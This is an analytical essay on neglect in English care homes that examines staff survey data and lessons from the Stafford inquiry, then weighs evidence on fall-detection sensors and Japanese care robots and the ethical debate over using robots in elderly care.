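Just over half of staff (51%) reported that at least one of the ten acts happened at least sometimes, and the reports came from all but one of the units. The most common acts were making a resident wait for care (26%), avoiding a resident with challenging behaviour (25%), not giving someone enough time to eat (19%) and taking too little care when moving someone (11%). Five per cent reported shouting, insults or harsh words. Only 14 people reported that anyone had hit or shaken a resident, and all but one of them said it almost never happened. Nearly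 all staff said colleagues usually spoke nicely to residents while washing or dressing them, but a third said staff never or almost never took a resident out for enjoyment.

The pattern looks more like Stafford than Winterbourne View, because waits and hurried meals were far more common than violence. The proportion reporting at least one act differed little by type of owner: 51% in private homes, 48% in council homes and 52% in charities' homes.

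Cooper and colleagues expected more reports from homes with fewer staff per resident, but did not find this. Reports were more common where staff scored higher on "depersonalisation", a form of burnout in which people become cold towards those they look after. The odds of a report were about 19% higher for each extra point on a home's average score. Staff numbers may still matter. Homes take on extra staff when residents need more help, so staff in a home with a high ratio of staff to residents may still have no time to spare. The King's Fund's *Social care 360* notes that homes with more staff per bed tend to have better CQC ratings.

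Staff were also slightly more likely to report abuse or neglect in homes where carers rated the quality of life of residents with dementia more highly. This may be chance, but the researchers also suggested that burnt-out staff notice less distress, or rate residents' lives well when the day's tasks are done on time. If so, managers can rely less on staff's own impressions.

The 51% is a share of staff, not residents. Several people may have reported the same incident, and making a resident wait can mean a delay of a few minutes while a carer helps somebody else. But the homes had volunteered to take part, the survey left out agency workers, and staff knew that managers would hear of any serious abuse, so the true figure could well be higher.

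Later surveys used different questions. In *Elder abuse in Norwegian nursing homes* (2020), 3,693 staff in 100 homes, nearly all public, answered questions about the past year. Among those who answered, 57.8% had seen a colleague neglect a resident at least once, and 60.3% admitted at least one abusive act. A review of international research, *Global approaches to older abuse research in institutional care settings* (2025), found that the share of staff who admitted neglect ranged from 1% to 46.9%, largely because researchers defined and measured it differently. These figures don't show whether care homes are better or worse than Stafford was, but they do show that neglect is common enough that a manager who hears of none has reason to be suspicious.

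### Which findings carry over

Francis's findings about how warnings got lost apply well to care homes. Managers and regulators ignored staff at Winterbourne View, and Orchid View had a good rating while residents lay soiled. His finding that basic care suffers first also applies, since waiting and hurried meals are the most common problems in the English survey. His emphasis on leadership is relevant too, as the CQC now calls leadership the area of social care most in need of improvement.

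The inquiry's account of how the neglect arose applies only in part to care homes. Homes have money troubles too, but these come from fees, rents and empty beds rather than an NHS savings target. The evidence that low staffing leads to neglect in homes is mixed. The inquiry's description of senior doctors withdrawing from management hardly applies, because homes do not employ consultants.

Care homes have no counterpart to the hospital's bid for foundation trust status or the dispute over its mortality figures. The lack of a mortality ratio is a loss because, although the Trust explained its own away, outsiders could see the figure and keep asking about it. Stafford Hospital also served a whole district, and enough of its patients had suffered for Julie Bailey to build a campaign. The relatives of residents in a 47-bed home may never meet one another, which would make a similar campaign harder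 to build.

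## Does automated monitoring prevent neglect?

Bedroom sensors could provide some of the evidence that care homes lack about daily care, because they work all night and record events even when nobody fills in a form. Several English pilots report that residents fell less often after homes installed them. But researchers have mostly counted falls, ambulance call-outs and response times, which leaves out most of what patients went through at Stafford. The best-supported finding is that help reaches fallen residents much sooner with some systems. The evidence that sensors prevent falls is weaker, and whether they prevent neglect depends mainly on what staff do after an alert.

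### From signal to response

The oldest of these devices is the bed or chair alarm. A pad registers the person's weight, and when the pressure disappears for a few seconds, a transmitter alerts staff by pager, light or buzzer. A carer then has to reach the bed before the person falls. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Cortés, Piñeros and colleagues, 2021) lists hospital trials whose bed alarms waited two to five seconds. A longer delay prevents alerts when someone only turns over, but it leaves the carer less time to get there. Some newer mattresses send separate alerts when a person sits up, moves to the edge of the bed and gets out. *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System*, a hospital study of one such mattress, explains that staff can choose to receive the early alerts for patients at greater risk.

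An acoustic monitor is a small unit in the bedroom that picks up sound and, in some models, movement. The care provider Agecare (2025) describes one at the Muscliff care home in Bournemouth. It detects changes in sound at night and alerts staff on their handheld devices when a resident calls for help, is awake or seems unusually restless. This lets staff leave longer gaps between routine checks and wake fewer residents.

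Radar sensors use reflected radio waves to detect where a person is and whether they are on the floor, without a camera or microphone. In July 2023 the Lancashire and South Cumbria integrated care board, the NHS body that plans and pays for health services in that area, introduced a low-cost radar system in care homes. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, reports that the system sent alerts for falls that had not happened and that staff felt it created work without enough benefit.

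The ICB then turned to an optical detector, the Nobi lamp, which hangs from the bedroom ceiling like an ordinary light. It contains a camera and software that analyses the images. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* explains that after a fall, a voice from the lamp asks whether the resident is all right. If nobody answers, or the resident calls for help, the lamp sends carers a message with an image of where and how the person fell. Residents can choose full images, stick figures or no images. The lamp also lights up softly when someone gets out of bed at night, and staff can set it to alert them when a particular resident sits on the edge of the bed. Carers press a button to pause it while they are in the room.

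The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), guidance for care providers, describes software that detects facial muscle movements that indicate pain. The carer then answers questions about signs such as how the resident is moving and what sounds they are making, and the software calculates a pain score. This could help people who cannot say that they are in pain, but it produces a score only when a carer stops to assess someone.

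Some software works without sensors by analysing what staff type about each resident in digital care records. Some programs audit these notes, and others use them to estimate who is likely to fall. Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, reviewed 33 studies from hospitals and long-term care, 13 of them on models that predict falls from care records or from the way people walk. Researchers had not tested most of these models on data from other places, or linked them to any change in care.

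### How many homes use them?

Digital records are now common in England. The government wanted at least 80% of registered care providers to have them by March 2025, and Capstick and colleagues report that the national programme was on track. Sensors are much rarer. According to the department's guidance, published on 29 September 2026, the tools already in use include sensors, acoustic monitoring and facial recognition, but many providers are still exploring AI and have not introduced any.

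Most of the published figures come from local pilots. Lancashire and South Cumbria put about 800 lamps into some 80 homes, covering about a fifth of their rooms. Smaller projects covered seven homes in Suffolk, six in Dorset and Bournemouth, and ten in north London. Together these pilots reached about a hundred homes, less than 1% of those in England, but the share with devices is higher because some homes have bought their own.

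Bed and chair alarms have been on sale for much longer, but nobody seems to know how common they are in care homes. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a review of research from several countries, found no formal survey of their use. In individual studies, between 21% and 75% of residents had alarms before their homes began to withdraw them.

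### Trials of bed and chair alarms

Hospitals tested these alarms first, with disappointing results. In an American trial published in 2012, Ronald Shorr and his colleagues gave staff on eight of 16 hospital units training and support to use bed alarms. Those units used alarms almost 36 times as much as the others, but their patients had no fewer falls or injuries. In Health Facilities Management's *Bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls*, Shorr blamed this partly on false alarms, which had led nurses to ignore many warnings. He added that a patient may already have fallen by the time the alarm sounds.

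Sahota, Drummond and colleagues (2013), in *REFINE (REducing Falls in In-patieNt Elderly)*, tested whether bed and chair sensors linked to pagers would reduce falls. Between 2009 and 2011 they recruited 1,839 older patients on three wards in Nottingham and chose half at random to have the sensors. The patients with sensors had 85 bedside falls, or 8.71 per 1,000 days in hospital, and the others had 83, or 9.84 per 1,000 days. The difference in rates could easily be due to chance. An earlier pilot on a single ward had suggested a reduction of 35%.

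The researchers also logged 120 problems with the equipment. In 40 cases somebody had disconnected a sensor or removed its batteries, or the transmitter had lost power. In 29 cases a working pager was on a desk or in a drawer, or a member of staff had taken it home. Nobody had to answer alerts for more than five patients at a time, but the researchers thought nurses might still have been unable to arrive in time.

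Cortés and colleagues combined three trials of bed and chair sensors and found that 3% of patients with sensors fell, compared with 2.4% of those without. This is weak evidence that alarms cause falls, because more than 90% of the patients came from Shorr's trial, which found no difference when it compared the change in fall rates on each unit.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of taking alarms away. Eighteen hospital wards in Melbourne, Australia, either cut their use of alarms or tried to stop using them. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand that alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 days of patient care. For wards that cut their use, the study narrowly ruled out an increase in falls that large. For wards that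 tried to stop, it could not rule out an increase of up to 3.68 falls per 1,000 days, so that result was uncertain. Patients on those wards reported less disturbed sleep, but they were also less likely to have a call bell within reach, which could have affected the number of falls.

These trials are good evidence that a bed alarm alone does little for hospital patients. Care home residents stay longer, so staff have more time to learn why a person falls and act on it.

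### Studies in care homes

*Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* (Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues, 2025) reports a French trial that randomly assigned 213 residents of three nursing homes to have a camera system in their bedrooms at night or to have none. When the system detected a fall, it alerted staff on their computers and phones. If the cause was unclear, a committee could allow a geriatrician to review the recorded images and change the resident's care. Over a year, residents with cameras had an average of 0.24 serious falls, compared with 0.49 for those without.

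The real difference was probably smaller. The averages include everybody who started the trial, although 31 of the 104 residents with cameras and 18 of the 109 without them died or dropped out before the end. Dividing the same falls by the number of people who finished gives roughly 0.34 and 0.58. Staff also knew who had a camera. The researchers thought that staff who distrusted the system may have watched the other residents more closely, and so recorded more of their falls. The trial ran from 2012 to 2017, on older equipment. Still, it is some of the best evidence that monitoring can prevent falls in a care home. It tested a camera combined with a doctor's review, whereas the nurses in Nottingham had only a pager.

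The largest English study evaluated the Nobi lamps. The ICB chose homes with many falls or ambulance calls and put most of the lamps in the rooms of residents at high risk. For the first few weeks, each lamp ran in "learning mode", recording falls without alerting anyone. Researchers from Lancaster University compared this period with the months after the alerts were switched on, using data on 840 residents and allowing for differences between residents and between dates. Falls decreased by about 32%, from 1.85 to about 1.28 per resident per month, and the average time before help arrived dropped from 11 minutes to 3.

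The lamps counted falls the same way before and after, so changes in how staff filled in forms could not have produced the result. But no comparison group stayed in learning mode. People tend to get a lamp after a bad spell of falls, and some would have fallen less in the following months anyway, a problem that comparing residents with themselves does not remove. The supplier provided the data, and ICB staff, who had commissioned the lamps, co-wrote the report.

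The researchers compared ambulance call-outs with those from homes without lamps and found a 23% reduction. One likely reason is that staff could check the images to see whether a resident had hit their head. The improvement in response times is the most believable result, because in learning mode staff received no alerts and had to discover falls themselves. A questionnaire on residents' quality of life showed no significant change.

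Recorded falls rose in the Suffolk homes, which had the same lamps in 87 rooms. The evaluator attributed this to the lamps detecting falls that nobody had seen. A home that starts monitoring may therefore look worse at first because more of its falls are recorded.

Most of the evidence for acoustic monitoring compares a home's falls before and after installation, without a control group of other homes. Albert (2017), in *Care home residents get lullabies, better sleep and fall down less*, reported a 34% decrease over a year at Drovers House in Rugby. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* gives a decrease of 49.2% across six homes in Dorset and Bournemouth, five of which saw positive outcomes. The Care Home Environment's *Award-winning North London project sees falls cut by 87 per cent* reports that falls at night decreased by "up to" 87% across ten homes,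 and by 56% in one home. These mostly consistent results are some evidence that monitoring reduces falls, but they may overstate the effect, because homes that volunteer for a pilot often have keen managers and failed projects seldom win awards.

In a recent review, Lee and colleagues concluded that detection systems had improved surveillance but had not consistently reduced falls or injuries. They judged four of the five randomised trials they found to have a high risk of bias. In another recent review, Capstick and colleagues examined 29 earlier publications. Most found no significant reduction in falls, but all three that looked at how long people lay on the floor found an improvement.

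### The 84% at Hartland House

The most widely repeated result comes from one 31-bedroom care home, Hartland House in Milnthorpe, Cumbria. NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB paid for a pilot of the lamps there (*New AI powered technology to help prevent vulnerable people falling*, 2023). Staff put lamps in the bedrooms of the eight residents who had fallen most, and after four months the home installed them in every room. *AI Preventing 84% of Falls, Reducing NHS pressures and Empowering Care Teams*, a case study published by the care technology trade body TSA, states that the home cut its falls by 84%.

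The case study compares Hartland House with and without the lamps, but it does not give the number of falls before or after, or the dates of the earlier period. It is also unclear which residents the 84% reduction covers. The case study attributes it to lamps across the whole home, whereas ITV News' *New AI lamps helping reduce residents' falls in care homes in Cumbria* (2024) reports the same figure after four months, when the home was only beginning to install lamps outside the first eight rooms.

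If the figure comes mainly from those eight residents, much of the reduction could have happened without the lamps, because staff chose those residents for having fallen so often. The number of falls would also be small. A drop from 25 falls to 4, for example, is 84%, and one frequent faller moving out or becoming unable to walk could explain much of it. The home also had an enthusiastic manager, and the ICB had picked it because it already kept good records of falls. The lamps may well have helped, but nobody can tell from this comparison by how much. Capstick and colleagues give a range of 55% to 84% for this home and a second one in the same early pilot.

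The case study nevertheless applied the percentage to the whole country. It assumed that lamps would prevent 84% of the 600,000 falls reported in care homes each year, or 1,381 falls a day. It also claimed that the lamp detects 100% of falls, but some staff in the later evaluation reported falls that it had missed, possibly because of poor Wi-Fi. Such claims are common in this field. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* includes a wearable device that was 100% accurate in a test where seven people acted out 35 falls.

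The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance refers care providers to two case studies of sensors, one of which is an account of Hartland House with the 84% in its title. NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026) had reported the results of the ICB's much larger study of the same lamps four months earlier. A manager deciding whether to buy the lamps should expect a result closer to the 32% in that study, and perhaps less.

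### How many false alerts for each fall?

False alerts are a problem even for a sensor that seems accurate, because falls are rare. In a hypothetical home, 40 residents have a total of 30 falls a year at night. This is close to the number implied by the averages Sawadogo and colleagues cite, which are 1.7 falls a year per nursing home resident, 46% of them at night. Each resident's sensor detects every fall and sends one false alert every five nights.

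False alerts per night: 40 ÷ 5 = 8

False alerts per year: 8 × 365 = 2,920

False alerts for each real fall: 2,920 ÷ 30 ≈ 97

About 99% of the alerts would be false, although each sensor makes a mistake only once in five nights. Staff would answer eight false alerts a night and find a resident on the floor about once every 12 nights. At three minutes each, the false alerts would take 24 minutes a night, which most homes could probably manage. The greater danger is that carers would learn that an alert hardly ever means a fall, so they would finish what they were doing before going to look.

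The number of false alerts for each real fall depends heavily on who has the sensors. In the lamp evaluation, residents fell 1.85 times a month before the alerts began. If 46% of those falls were at night, a sensor with the same error rate would send only about seven false alerts for each real fall. This is a strong reason to start with the people who fall most often. One manager in the evaluation wanted a lamp in every room, which would have meant more false alerts for each fall.

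Staff in the lamp evaluation mostly found alerts easy to deal with, but some reported false alerts when a resident moved an arm or leg over the side of the bed or when cleaners were working. By contrast, Sawadogo and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which only 12% of French nursing home professionals said the camera system supported them in their work, and 76% would not have bought it for a relative. They put this down to alerts when nobody had fallen.

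Staff can also respond to an accurate alert too late to prevent a fall. Pu and colleagues cite research on hospital alarms in which 52% of activations were false. Nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive, and someone who is unsteady on their feet can fall in much less time.

### Would sensors have exposed Stafford?

Francis did not consider whether sensors like these would have revealed the neglect, so any answer is an inference from the events that he and the Healthcare Commission described. In some of them, staff did not know that a patient needed help, because the patient could not reach or press a call button, or fell when nobody was watching. An acoustic monitor or fall detector could have alerted staff in such cases, and would have been particularly useful for patients too confused to call for help.

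In most of the accounts, the call bell worked but staff failed to respond. A second signal would not have helped unless somebody was free to answer it. Nurses who switched off heart monitors would probably have done the same with an unfamiliar sensor. These devices would also have missed much of the other neglect, since a fall detector does not detect a meal left out of reach or a soiled bed. An acoustic monitor might pick up a patient calling out, but shouting had not always brought staff at Stafford.

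Software that analyses records might have caught some of the clinical mistakes. It would have added up the nurses' warning scores correctly and could have alerted a doctor to high ones automatically. But it could only have used the observations that nurses entered. Some nurses later signed forms for hourly rounds they had not made, and software reading forms like these would have counted the care as given.

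A sensor log is better evidence than a signed form because staff do not write it. The most useful log at Stafford would have been a simple record of when each call bell rang and how long staff took to answer. A list of patients who had waited 40 minutes would have been much harder for the board to misunderstand than complaint totals, and managers could not have blamed the waits on clinical coding.

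Somebody would still have had to look at the log, and the Trust had made little use of the mortality software it bought. A summary could also have hidden the worst cases. In the lamp evaluation, the average response time after alerts began was about 3 minutes, but the longest was 362 minutes, or just over six hours. A resident may have lain on the floor for most of a night, or the figure may be a data error. A director who saw only the average would not know to ask about it. Response times also do not show what the carer did on arrival.

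### What monitoring adds, and what it may replace

The case for monitoring is strongest at night, when two or three carers may be looking after a whole home and residents with dementia may not remember a fall by morning. Carers may look in only every hour or two, and a sensor covers the time between checks. Capstick and colleagues describe a woman with unexplained bruises whose monitoring lamp showed that she was regularly falling at night and getting herself back to bed. Staff turned on the night light and fitted a grab rail, and she fell much less. Another resident, who was taking blood thinners, denied having fallen until staff checked the images.

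Alerts are also harder to ignore than a bell ringing in a corridor, because they go to a particular person's phone and the system records how long that person takes to respond. Staff can still avoid alerts, as the abandoned pagers in Nottingham show, but an abandoned phone would leave a long list of unanswered alerts.

The records that a monitoring system keeps may matter more than its alerts. Researchers at Lancaster University worked out response times for hundreds of residents without asking staff how quickly they responded. An inspector, or a council that pays for residents' care, could do the same, which would be a great improvement on ratings that rely on a provider's own assessment. A log of response times could also measure some of the waiting that staff reported in Cooper and colleagues' survey. Inspectors and councils would need access to the data, though, and residents may have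 good reasons to object to a camera in their bedroom.

The main argument against relying on monitoring is that falls are a poor measure of neglect, because a home can reduce them by keeping residents in their chairs. In the lamp evaluation, residents aged 95 and over fell much less than younger ones, and the researchers suggested that this might be because they moved around less. A decrease in falls could falsely reassure a home's board, as the ratings did the Trust's directors.

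Alerts can also encourage the wrong response. One manager wrote that when a resident gets out of bed, staff can now arrive sooner to "settle them". People often get up at night because they need the toilet. A carer who helps a woman back into bed without asking why she got up may prevent a fall but leave her to wet the sheets, as happened to many patients at Stafford.

Homes may also use the devices to justify fewer visits. The Hartland House case study promotes the lamp as a way to do without nightly rounds. South West London ICB's *AI in care homes to reduce falls and hospital stays* reports a 75% reduction in "unnecessary" physical checks at night, and values the time saved at about £13,000 a year for each member of staff. The ICB expected staff to spend that time on other care, but an owner short of money could employ fewer staff instead. Fewer checks let residents sleep, but a carer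 who looks in may notice an empty glass or a wet bed, which a fall detector would not report.

In the Lancashire and South Cumbria homes, most managers saw no change in how staff monitored residents at night, and 89% had not reduced one-to-one supervision. Falls decreased while staff were still making their usual checks, so the study does not show whether it would be safe to stop those checks.

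## Can robots make up for too few staff?

A sensor can alert carers that a resident has fallen, but somebody still has to go and help. Governments and manufacturers have long hoped that robots could do some of this work in countries that are short of carers. No robot in ordinary use can look after a care home resident by itself. The main evidence on staffing comes from Japan, where homes with robots had more staff than homes without them, but the most common "robots" were monitoring sensors. The strongest ethical objection to care robots concerns what managers may do with the money saved.

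### What the machines can do

Lifting robots help a carer move someone between a bed, a wheelchair and a toilet. Some stand on the floor and take the person's weight, and others are powered supports that the carer wears. With both, a carer has to fetch the device, position the resident and stay throughout. The Resyone is a bed that avoids lifting because part of it turns into a wheelchair. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* reports that it let residents with severe care needs spend time in more places. During the study, carers became only slightly more positive about its effect on their physical burden and on the number of staff needed.

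Companion robots respond to touch and speech. PARO, a furry robot seal, moves its head, blinks and plays recordings of real seals. Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, leads games and exercises. The World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018) reported that about 500 Japanese care homes had a Pepper, though some staff found it hard to set up. Pepper's maker has since discontinued it. A columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) visited a Japanese facility where a Pepper sat slumped in a corner until staff rebooted it for an exercise class, in which a human handler did the same movements beside it.

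A relative or doctor can steer a telepresence robot from elsewhere and use its screen to see and talk to a resident. Delivery robots carry medicines and other supplies along corridors. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which feeding robots let some people eat more independently and automated baths took over part of the work of washing them.

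Humanoid robots that could do several of these jobs are still experimental. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser described a laboratory demonstration of AIREC, a 330-pound prototype at Waseda University in Tokyo that can roll a man from his back onto his side, as carers do to change a pad or prevent bedsores. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes another robot, which does some nursing tasks by itself and others by remote control. Its developers point out that nursing homes are less orderly than factories, and that residents' needs vary and require closer contact.

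*A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a trial of a simpler, wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in a New Hampshire apartment. The robot plays exercise videos for Brian Marquis, who has dementia, and reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. His wife, who uses a wheelchair, had contacted a robotics professor because the couple could not find enough home carers. According to the story, humanoid robots are far from useful in most homes, and are dangerous to people with limited mobility if the robots fall over.

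Reminders help people who can feed themselves, but none of these machines can get a confused person out of bed, take them to the toilet and clean them without a carer.

### The work that robots add

The fullest account of robots in daily use comes from James Wright, an anthropologist who spent seven months in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, which had 80 residents and 37 care staff. He watched how the staff worked before, during and after a trial of three robots: PARO, Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug. He published his main findings in 2019, so the machines are now old, but his explanation of why they failed is still useful.

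The care workers rejected Hug more firmly than perhaps any other robot, even though they lifted residents by hand and more than 80% of them had back pain. Wright told Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that they wanted to care with their own hands, and that one said the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of Wright's later book, describes how staff had to fetch Hug before every transfer and how it blocked rooms and hallways that were too small for it. Transfers had also been a time for joking and gossip with residents.

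Staff had to clean, store, update and move all three robots. Wright concluded that the robots created more tasks, took some of the skill out of the work and raised the home's costs. The home did later adopt robot vacuum cleaners because nobody on the staff wanted to clean the floors. Managers and staff at several other Japanese homes told him that people had largely stopped using their robots within a few months.

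This is only one home, but other research describes similar problems. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites a report that about half of the Japanese facilities with robotic equipment did not seem to be using it effectively. In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, a study of Canadian staff, a robot could save staff work when they helped residents communicate, but units that were short of staff struggled to find time to use and maintain it. Robots may therefore be hardest to use in the homes that most need them.

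The review *Retaining Healthcare Workers* includes a study in which nurses who spent more effort keeping robots running reported more time pressure. This effort was also linked to missed care, meaning tasks that nurses leave undone. The link with time pressure was weak, and may exist because overstretched nurses find any machine more of a burden. In another study in the review, however, nurses who thought that robots let them concentrate on nursing were more satisfied with their jobs.

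Care workers don't object to robots in general. Trainum, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Staff’s Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, reviewed 15 studies and found that nursing staff wanted robots to take on physically demanding work and were divided about social tasks. The review covered only studies that asked staff what they would want from a robot before anyone had built or introduced it, while the staff at Sakura had to work with a real one, so its findings only seem to contradict what happened to Hug. Lifting equipment can still succeed over a longer period. The Japanese researchers who reported its poor use had also found that, after long use of a transfer aid, carers spoke to a resident more often and both smiled more.

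Unlike Sakura, English care homes generally use hoists and discourage staff from lifting people by hand. A lifting robot in England would mostly replace another machine, so it would probably prevent fewer back injuries than in Japan. Its main attraction might be that one carer could do a transfer that now takes two.

### Staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has promoted care robots for many years. Vogt and Koenig recall a senior politician who insisted in 2006 that robots and information technology would prevent any shortage of carers. The government now expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Robots have not solved the problem, but they may have reduced it.

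Eggleston and colleagues, in a study published in a journal in August 2026, used a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, when robots were still new to most of them. About 26% of the homes had at least one robot. The survey counted monitoring systems that alert staff when a resident leaves bed or falls as robots, and these were the most common type, found in 14.9% of homes. Only 7.7% had lifting robots, 5.3% had robots that help residents to move, use the toilet or bathe, and 2.8% had communication robots. The results are therefore largely about automated monitoring rather than robots that physically care for residents.

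Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in their management, money or difficulty in recruiting. The researchers therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that affected whether a home bought a robot but had no other effect on its staffing. From 2015, Japan's regional governments could use national funds to subsidise robots, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Regions planned to subsidise between 0 and 1.16 robots per home. If homes in generous regions have more staff than similar homes elsewhere, and the subsidies are the only relevant difference, the robots are the likely cause.

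By this method, having a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. All the growth was among staff on temporary or part-time contracts. The number of regular staff appeared to fall, but this could be due to chance. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to report trouble keeping staff, although the researchers could not show that fewer people left.

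An effect of 28% is hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, so this would mean about 12 extra people, and the robot may have been only a bed sensor. A simpler comparison, which adjusted for differences between homes but did not use the subsidies, found that homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff. The researchers think this understates the effect, because homes that struggle to recruit may be more likely to buy robots. They also checked that labour markets were similar in regions with and without subsidies. But regions that offered subsidies may also have helped their homes in ways the data do not capture.

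Neither figure shows that residents received more care, because the survey counted staff, not the hours they worked. A home that replaces one full-time carer with two half-time carers has more staff but provides the same hours of care. The study did not measure residents' health either. The announcement from Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, therefore claims more than the evidence supports. The paper itself presents the number of nurses only as a hint that care may have improved.

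*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, did cover residents. It used surveys of homes from 2020 and 2022 and found that those with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers. *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a summary by the think tank ITIF, gives reductions of 26% in pressure ulcers and 7% in falls at night. The lower use of restraints is plausible, since staff who get an alert when someone stands up have less reason to tie that person to a chair. But homes with robots that help residents to move had more falls.

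These are associations based on the homes' own reports. Eggleston and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which larger homes, and homes with other equipment and a manager responsible for employment, were more likely to have robots. Such homes may also be better at preventing pressure ulcers. The staffing effect was far smaller than the 2017 data suggest. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the researchers report that homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots, and that doubling this number was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses.

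Some evidence also suggests that robots change who does the work. Lee told Engineers Ireland that robots were associated with higher demand for part-time, less experienced staff and lower demand for experienced staff. The Trust at Stafford also made its wards rely more on less qualified staff, with poor results, though a care home needs fewer nurses than a hospital ward.

Managers seem to like monitoring robots more than carers do. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 Japanese nursing home managers, 72.1% agreed that the robots relieved workers' mental stress. In a government survey, 42% of workers who had used the robots said they reduced the psychological burden. The questions were not identical, but the gap suggests that homes should ask carers themselves whether a robot helps them.

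The finding that robots did not replace staff may not hold in England. All the Japanese homes in the 2017 study were non-profit, and Japanese law required at least one carer or nurse for every three residents. Most English homes are commercial, and no law sets a minimum number of staff for them. English owners therefore have more to gain from replacing staff and fewer rules to prevent it.

### Does the robot seal work?

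Most studies of robots in care homes are about companionship rather than physical help. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Tunis and colleagues, 2023) covers 69 studies, 60 of social robots and only six of robots that helped carers with their work. The studies often reported better moods and more conversation with other people. But only seven were randomised trials, and two-thirds of the studies that gave their size had no more than 25 participants.

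*The Use of Robotic Technology in the Healthcare of People* (Leonardsen, Hardeland and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of PARO, a robot seal, and two of them excluded participants who took no interest in it. In one of those two, six of the 20 patients refused to play with the seal. Results from the other 14 can't show what a home should expect if it buys one for everybody.

Wendy Moyle and her colleagues published a much stronger trial in 2017. They recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia, and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In the first, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same sessions with PARO's robotic functions switched off, which made it a soft toy. The third group had their usual care.

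On video, residents with the working PARO robot looked at it and talked more than those with the toy, which was PARO's only advantage over the toy. Residents with PARO also showed more pleasure and a little less agitation than those who had usual care. A standard rating scale for agitation found no difference between the three groups. A cost analysis of the trial estimated the extra cost per resident at about 50 Australian dollars for PARO and 37 for the toy, and found the toy very slightly better value for reducing agitation.

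The trial is nearly ten years old, and its results may not apply to newer companion robots, which can hold a conversation. Its design is still the right one, because a trial that compares a robot only with usual care cannot separate the effect of the robotics from the effect of giving a lonely person something to hold.

### Is a robot better than nobody?

One argument for care robots is that they could prevent neglect. A woman who cannot turn over in bed will get pressure sores if nobody turns her, however kind her carers are. If a machine turned her every two hours and fed her at mealtimes, she would be safer and more comfortable than many of Stafford's patients were. Johnston (2022), in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly*, observes that robots do not get tired, distracted or irritable. Some people might prefer a machine for intimate tasks because it would embarrass them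 less.

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against care robots in 2006. They argued that almost every care task involves older people's social and emotional needs, which robots cannot meet. Robots that did the chores could free carers to spend more time with residents, but the Sparrows thought economic pressure would probably lead homes to save money instead, leaving residents with less human contact than before. They also argued that replacing real company with an imitation was wrong in itself.

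Care workers tend to agree that physical tasks have a social side. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, 2024), a study of seven care workers and three people in their care in Austria, found that good care depended on trust built up through time and routine. The staff at Sakura felt the same about lifting. Yet they willingly gave up vacuuming, so the argument is much weaker for jobs with little resident contact.

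Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey took a more moderate position in 2012. They listed six worries, including less human contact, a feeling of being treated as an object, loss of privacy and liberty, and deception that treats adults like children. But they concluded that, if introduced with foresight and careful guidelines, robots could make older people less dependent and give them more chances to meet others.

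People use the word "dignity" in contradictory ways, so in 2014 Amanda Sharkey tried to define it more precisely using the capability approach, a theory that judges a life by what a person is able to do and be. By this standard, a bed that becomes a wheelchair adds to a resident's dignity if it gets her to the dining room. A companion robot reduces it if staff use it to keep her quiet in her bedroom. The test is helpful because it covers how a home uses a robot as well as the robot itself.

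Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, also writing in 2014, gave most weight to the older person's own choices. Their argument implies that someone who prefers a robot to a carer should be able to have one, even if others think human company would be better for them. But they were writing about people who live at home and can make their own decisions. Most care home residents have dementia, and many cannot weigh up such a choice.

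The charge of deception has drawn the most direct replies. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh disputed that deception in care is always wrong and that robots necessarily deceive. The case of Ito, a resident with dementia at Sakura, shows how hard this is to judge. She became so attached to PARO that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she talked to people less. Some staff thought it was good for her, and others feared it was making her dementia worse. Drawing on disability research, Hundt suggests that she may have found the seal comforting or wanted time away from noise and company, and that taking the seal away could have denied her a choice. Nobody seems to have established which explanation was true.

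I find the deception objection weaker than the one about staffing.

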